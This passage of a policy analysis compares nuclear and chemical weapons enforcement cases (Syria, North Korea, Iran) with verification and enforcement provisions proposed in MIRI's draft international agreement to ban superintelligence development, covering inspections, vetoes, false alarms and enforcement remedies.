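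Syria went through this procedure after OPCW investigators in 2020 blamed its air force for sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to comply and ordered twice-yearly inspections at two sites linked to the attacks, HSToday reported. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and hold office. Russia blocked anything stricter in the Security Council, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). Majority voting let the parties condemn a state with a powerful protector, but only with a penalty that Syria could tolerate.

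### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to accept inspections, but it did not do so until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, about 1% of a significant quantity, on one occasion in 1990.

Inspectors took wipe samples from the equipment. One form of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste did not match the declared plutonium either. The inspectors knew within months that the declaration was false, but could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

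American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like waste stores. Their contents might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection. North Korea called the sites military, refused, and on 12 March gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which in May passed a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. China, which could have vetoed anything stronger, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that would have shown how long the fuel had been in use. That destroyed much of the remaining evidence.

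The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under an October 1994 deal, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. North Korea did not have to settle the old discrepancies until construction was well advanced, and construction never got that far. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, which lasted eight years.

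In 2002 Washington accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already given 89 of the required 90 days' notice in 1993. The Board reported it to the Security Council again in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop the programme.

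### Iran up to the strikes

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. The IAEA investigated and found that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. European governments hoped to negotiate a halt, so the IAEA's Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance and until February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. The Council then demanded that Iran stop enriching and, from December 2006, imposed sanctions. Iran had about 160 linked centrifuges in early 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

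In 2015 Iran and six powers agreed a deal that limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% and lengthened its breakout time from a few months to about a year. The deal also included two procedures for getting round a blocked vote.

One procedure in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal covered IAEA access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the IAEA had not agreed on access within 14 days of a request, an eight-member commission had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, how to resolve the dispute. Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, Russia and China held only three of the eight votes, so they could not block an inspection without another member's support.

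Under the other, known as snapback, any of the powers could complain to the Security Council that Iran was breaking the deal. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by 2021. It also ended the extra access it had granted and took down IAEA cameras. Britain later told the Security Council that more than 60 IAEA reports over six years had detailed this escalation, according to *Non-proliferation*, a United Nations meeting transcript.

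On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined nine days later.

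### Iran since the strikes

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not seen the material since the strikes nearly 18 months ago. The IAEA usually aims to detect a theft within one month.

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation by law in late June 2025, citing the attacks and the IAEA's failure to condemn them. The IAEA (2025) reports that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites by November. They have never returned to the bombed ones. A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's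 *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the talks stalled, and fighting had resumed by September.

On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, a step the Statute had required since the finding of June 2025. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors call this step a "mandatory action" that the Board postponed for more than a year to give Iran more chances.

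Little has followed the referral. The Security Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. Both countries also reject the old sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in 2025 and say it restored six Security Council resolutions on 28 September 2025. Middle East Eye reported that a Russian and Chinese resolution to delay it failed. Russia maintains that the sanctions have no legal force, and The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that it and China opposed reviving the committee that oversees them. Snapback therefore formally bypassed the veto, but Russia and China refuse to apply the sanctions, as they are required to do.

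The IAEA said in its 13 November report that it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted any declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. In the last quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

Each side blames the other. The Western powers point out that, according to Grossi, nothing technical prevents a visit. Iran told other member states in November that it had no guarantee that information from inspections would not guide further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has obvious reasons to hide its uranium even without that fear. But the fear has some basis, because the United States sits on the Board and has bombed sites that inspectors used to visit.

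### What inspectors missed and what governments let pass

| Episode | What inspectors knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea separates plutonium before 1992 | Nothing, as they had no access | Waited seven years for inspections to begin |
| North Korea refuses an inspection, 1993 | That its declaration was false | Asked it to reconsider, then postponed the question |
| North Korea leaves the NPT, 2003 | That their seals and cameras were gone | Imposed no UN sanctions until the 2006 test |
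| Iran hides enrichment, 1985 to 2002 | Almost nothing | Took more than four years to impose sanctions once they knew |
| Iran exceeds the 2015 limits, 2019 to 2025 | How much uranium it had, and how enriched | Failed to revive the deal |
| Iran's stockpile since June 2025 | Nothing new | Bombed the plants, and referred Iran 15 months later |

The clearest failure of detection was missing Iran's hidden work before 2002, and it had the same cause as the failure in Iraq. In most of the other episodes, governments had the facts they needed. For example, better instruments at Yongbyon would not have changed China's position in the Security Council.

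Governments may sometimes have been right to hold back. The 1994 deal stopped North Korea from making plutonium at its known plants for eight years, and nobody knows whether sanctions or air strikes would have done as well. But the harm from holding back grows if the violator keeps working during the talks, as Iran did after 2018.

The loss of Iran's stockpile is different, because inspectors were measuring the uranium until the bombing started. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three plants that could enrich it further. They also ended the inspections, which were the best source of information about where the uranium was.

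### Who sends the inspectors

A Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at how past agreements chose their judges, covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Institutional inspectors, who work for an international body, appear in 47.4% of multilateral cases but only 4.9% of bilateral ones. In nearly all other bilateral cases, the two states inspect each other. The percentages seem to be shares of mechanisms, since they match 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, and one treaty may have several mechanisms.

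The study attributes the difference to the number of states involved. Two states can manage mutual inspections, but a hundred cannot easily coordinate them, and a violator finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The study identifies a pattern in what negotiators chose, but does not measure which type of inspector caught more cheating.

One of the study's proposals is that an unexplained anomaly in computing should automatically start an inspection, because states avoid accusing one another, especially when a suspect has a great power behind it. The Iranian case is evidence of this reluctance, since even a report that the Statute made mandatory waited 15 months for a vote.

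The difficulty with automatic triggers is false alarms. An agency that balanced the computing ledgers of 200 large data centres every day would make 73,000 checks a year. At the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier for plutonium, these would trigger about 3,650 needless inspections, more than all the IAEA's field verifications in 2025. To cut these to about seven a year, the agency would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which would raise the smallest hidden run it could reliably detect from 3.3 standard deviations to about 5.4. To detect runs as small as before, it would need measurements about 1.6 times as accurate as the ledgers described earlier, which were already demanding.

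The inspectors would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits tenure to seven years.

Cost alone should not prevent a treaty. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, roughly the price of 1,600 H100 chips in 2025. It would be harder to get governments to accept an international official who earns more than their ministers. A ban like the one MIRI proposes would also put many AI researchers out of work, which would make recruiting easier. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Inspectors who hoped to join an AI company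 later would still have a reason to treat it leniently.

### The MIRI draft's council of two

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each block any decision of the Executive Council. A similar veto makes the regime strict before a training run, because inspectors from either country can withhold approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. After a suspected violation, however, the Council veto protects the violator, because either country can block a response.

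Scher and colleagues say they modelled their draft's challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes to stop it. But under their text, the draft's own Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. If the United States suspected a site in China, China would have to agree to the inspection and to the inspectors. China would also have to agree to any ruling that it had violated the agreement.

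Other parties would have no such protection. If France broke the limits, the United States and China could order it to give up its chips. The NPT has a similar inequality, but MIRI's ban is supposed to bind the two states that have most of the chips.

Article XII offers a way round the deadlock. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the draft may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying them in military strikes. These are a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, and the other parties agree not to treat them as aggression. A party needs no prior ruling to act. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and if the country that acted is a member, it could veto any penalty.

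So one government's judgment would replace the missing ruling, and governments have been badly wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no such programme. Scher and colleagues would reply that states act on their own judgment anyway, and that a text can at least require them to state their evidence, targets and conditions for stopping. They also expect a clear threat of force to deter violations.

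They cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but Iran has since barred inspectors, which is a warning about that precedent. The draft's inspectors would keep a register of the location of every large chip cluster, and under Article XII that register could serve as a target list. A government that feared a strike would have a reason to under-report its chips or to bar inspectors in a crisis. Strikes would still destroy chips that are hard to replace, but they could not destroy copies of a model already stored elsewhere.

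The draft also discusses a less violent remedy, in which American and Chinese officials install killswitches in each other's chip clusters so that either side could permanently shut down the other's. A shutdown would take minutes and require no vote. However, the switch would give a rival, or a hacker who took it over, control over hospitals and banks that run on those chips. A switch that only paused the chips, and let them restart after an inspection, would make a false alarm much less damaging.

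### Whether any ruling could come in time

| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Request for special inspection, February 1993 | Security Council resolution, May 1993 | 3 months |
| Iran | Natanz revealed, August 2002 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| Syria | Gas attacks, March 2017 | Loss of voting rights, April 2021 | 4 years 1 month |
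| Iran | Non-compliance finding, June 2025 | Report to the Security Council, September 2026 | 15 months |

MIRI's deadlines are much shorter. An accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and it must open a site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for an inspection. If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could be inside about six days after the first complaint.

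At the speeds assumed earlier, about 2,000 chips reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in six days. If somebody complained on the first day, inspectors might interrupt a run of that size, but 100,000 chips would finish in under three hours. Inspectors would have more time if a dangerous system needed far more computing than the limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips 12 days, which leaves some time for a quick ruling, but not for one that takes as long as the fastest nuclear case.

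An agreement on exemptions can avoid much of this by copying snapback. The technical body could issue the medical company's permission one week at a time and renew it only if inspectors had full access. If inspectors were refused access, the permission would lapse without anyone having to prove a violation, and neither Washington nor Beijing could use a veto to keep the training going. If the chips ran on a metered allowance, they would also stop working. UN sanctions on Iran cannot force a stop like this when Russia and China ignore them.

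The drawback is that either power could harass the other's companies by claiming that access was incomplete. A short appeal to a panel of technical experts, with the chips idle meanwhile, would limit the damage. This would suit a training run, which can wait a few days, much better than a diagnostic service that doctors are already using. None of this would help against a government that took over the company's cluster and removed the meters, and the parties would then have to fall back on sanctions and force.

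### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Some scholars, and public figures such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, thinks the agency offers useful lessons but gives several reasons for caution.

Governments founded the IAEA after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so they agreed on the danger. Experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI agency could begin with a register of chips and gain powers as the evidence grew, much as the IAEA gained the Additional Protocol only after Iraq's hidden programme came to light. But that took the IAEA four decades, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

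Wasil's main objection is that neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can enforce anything, so the outcome depends on the great powers. The cases above support this. Still, findings from a neutral agency can make it easier for rivals to act together. Russia and China voted for the sanctions on Iran from 2006 to 2010, after the IAEA had documented its findings for years. They opposed the 2026 referral, when their relations with the West were far worse. An agency's evidence probably helps when the great powers are undecided but does little once they have taken sides.

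The IAEA is also a poor model for inspecting the United States and China. The NPT does not oblige either to accept safeguards, and the IAEA inspects some of their civilian plants only because they volunteered. A ban on superintelligence would mainly concern those two countries. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other are a closer precedent, and the Uppsala figures show how common that arrangement is between two rivals. The MIRI draft combines an international technical body with separate American and Chinese verification efforts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also oppose giving the job to the IAEA. They would create a new body organised like the OPCW, with continuous monitoring like that of the 337-facility network that detects nuclear tests.

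Agreements also depend on who is in power. The United States left the 2015 deal little more than two years after it took effect. Wasil replies that an AI agreement has to last only until researchers, perhaps in a joint international laboratory, have learned to control advanced AI, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on what remains when an agreement collapses. Iran kept its centrifuges and expertise under the deal, and it was enriching to 60% less than three years after the American withdrawal. The MIRI draft leaves chips running under supervision and requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. A state that gave one day's notice, as North Korea did, would still have all its chips. If the agreement had held back research for a decade, many of its rivals' best AI researchers might also have retired or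 changed careers.
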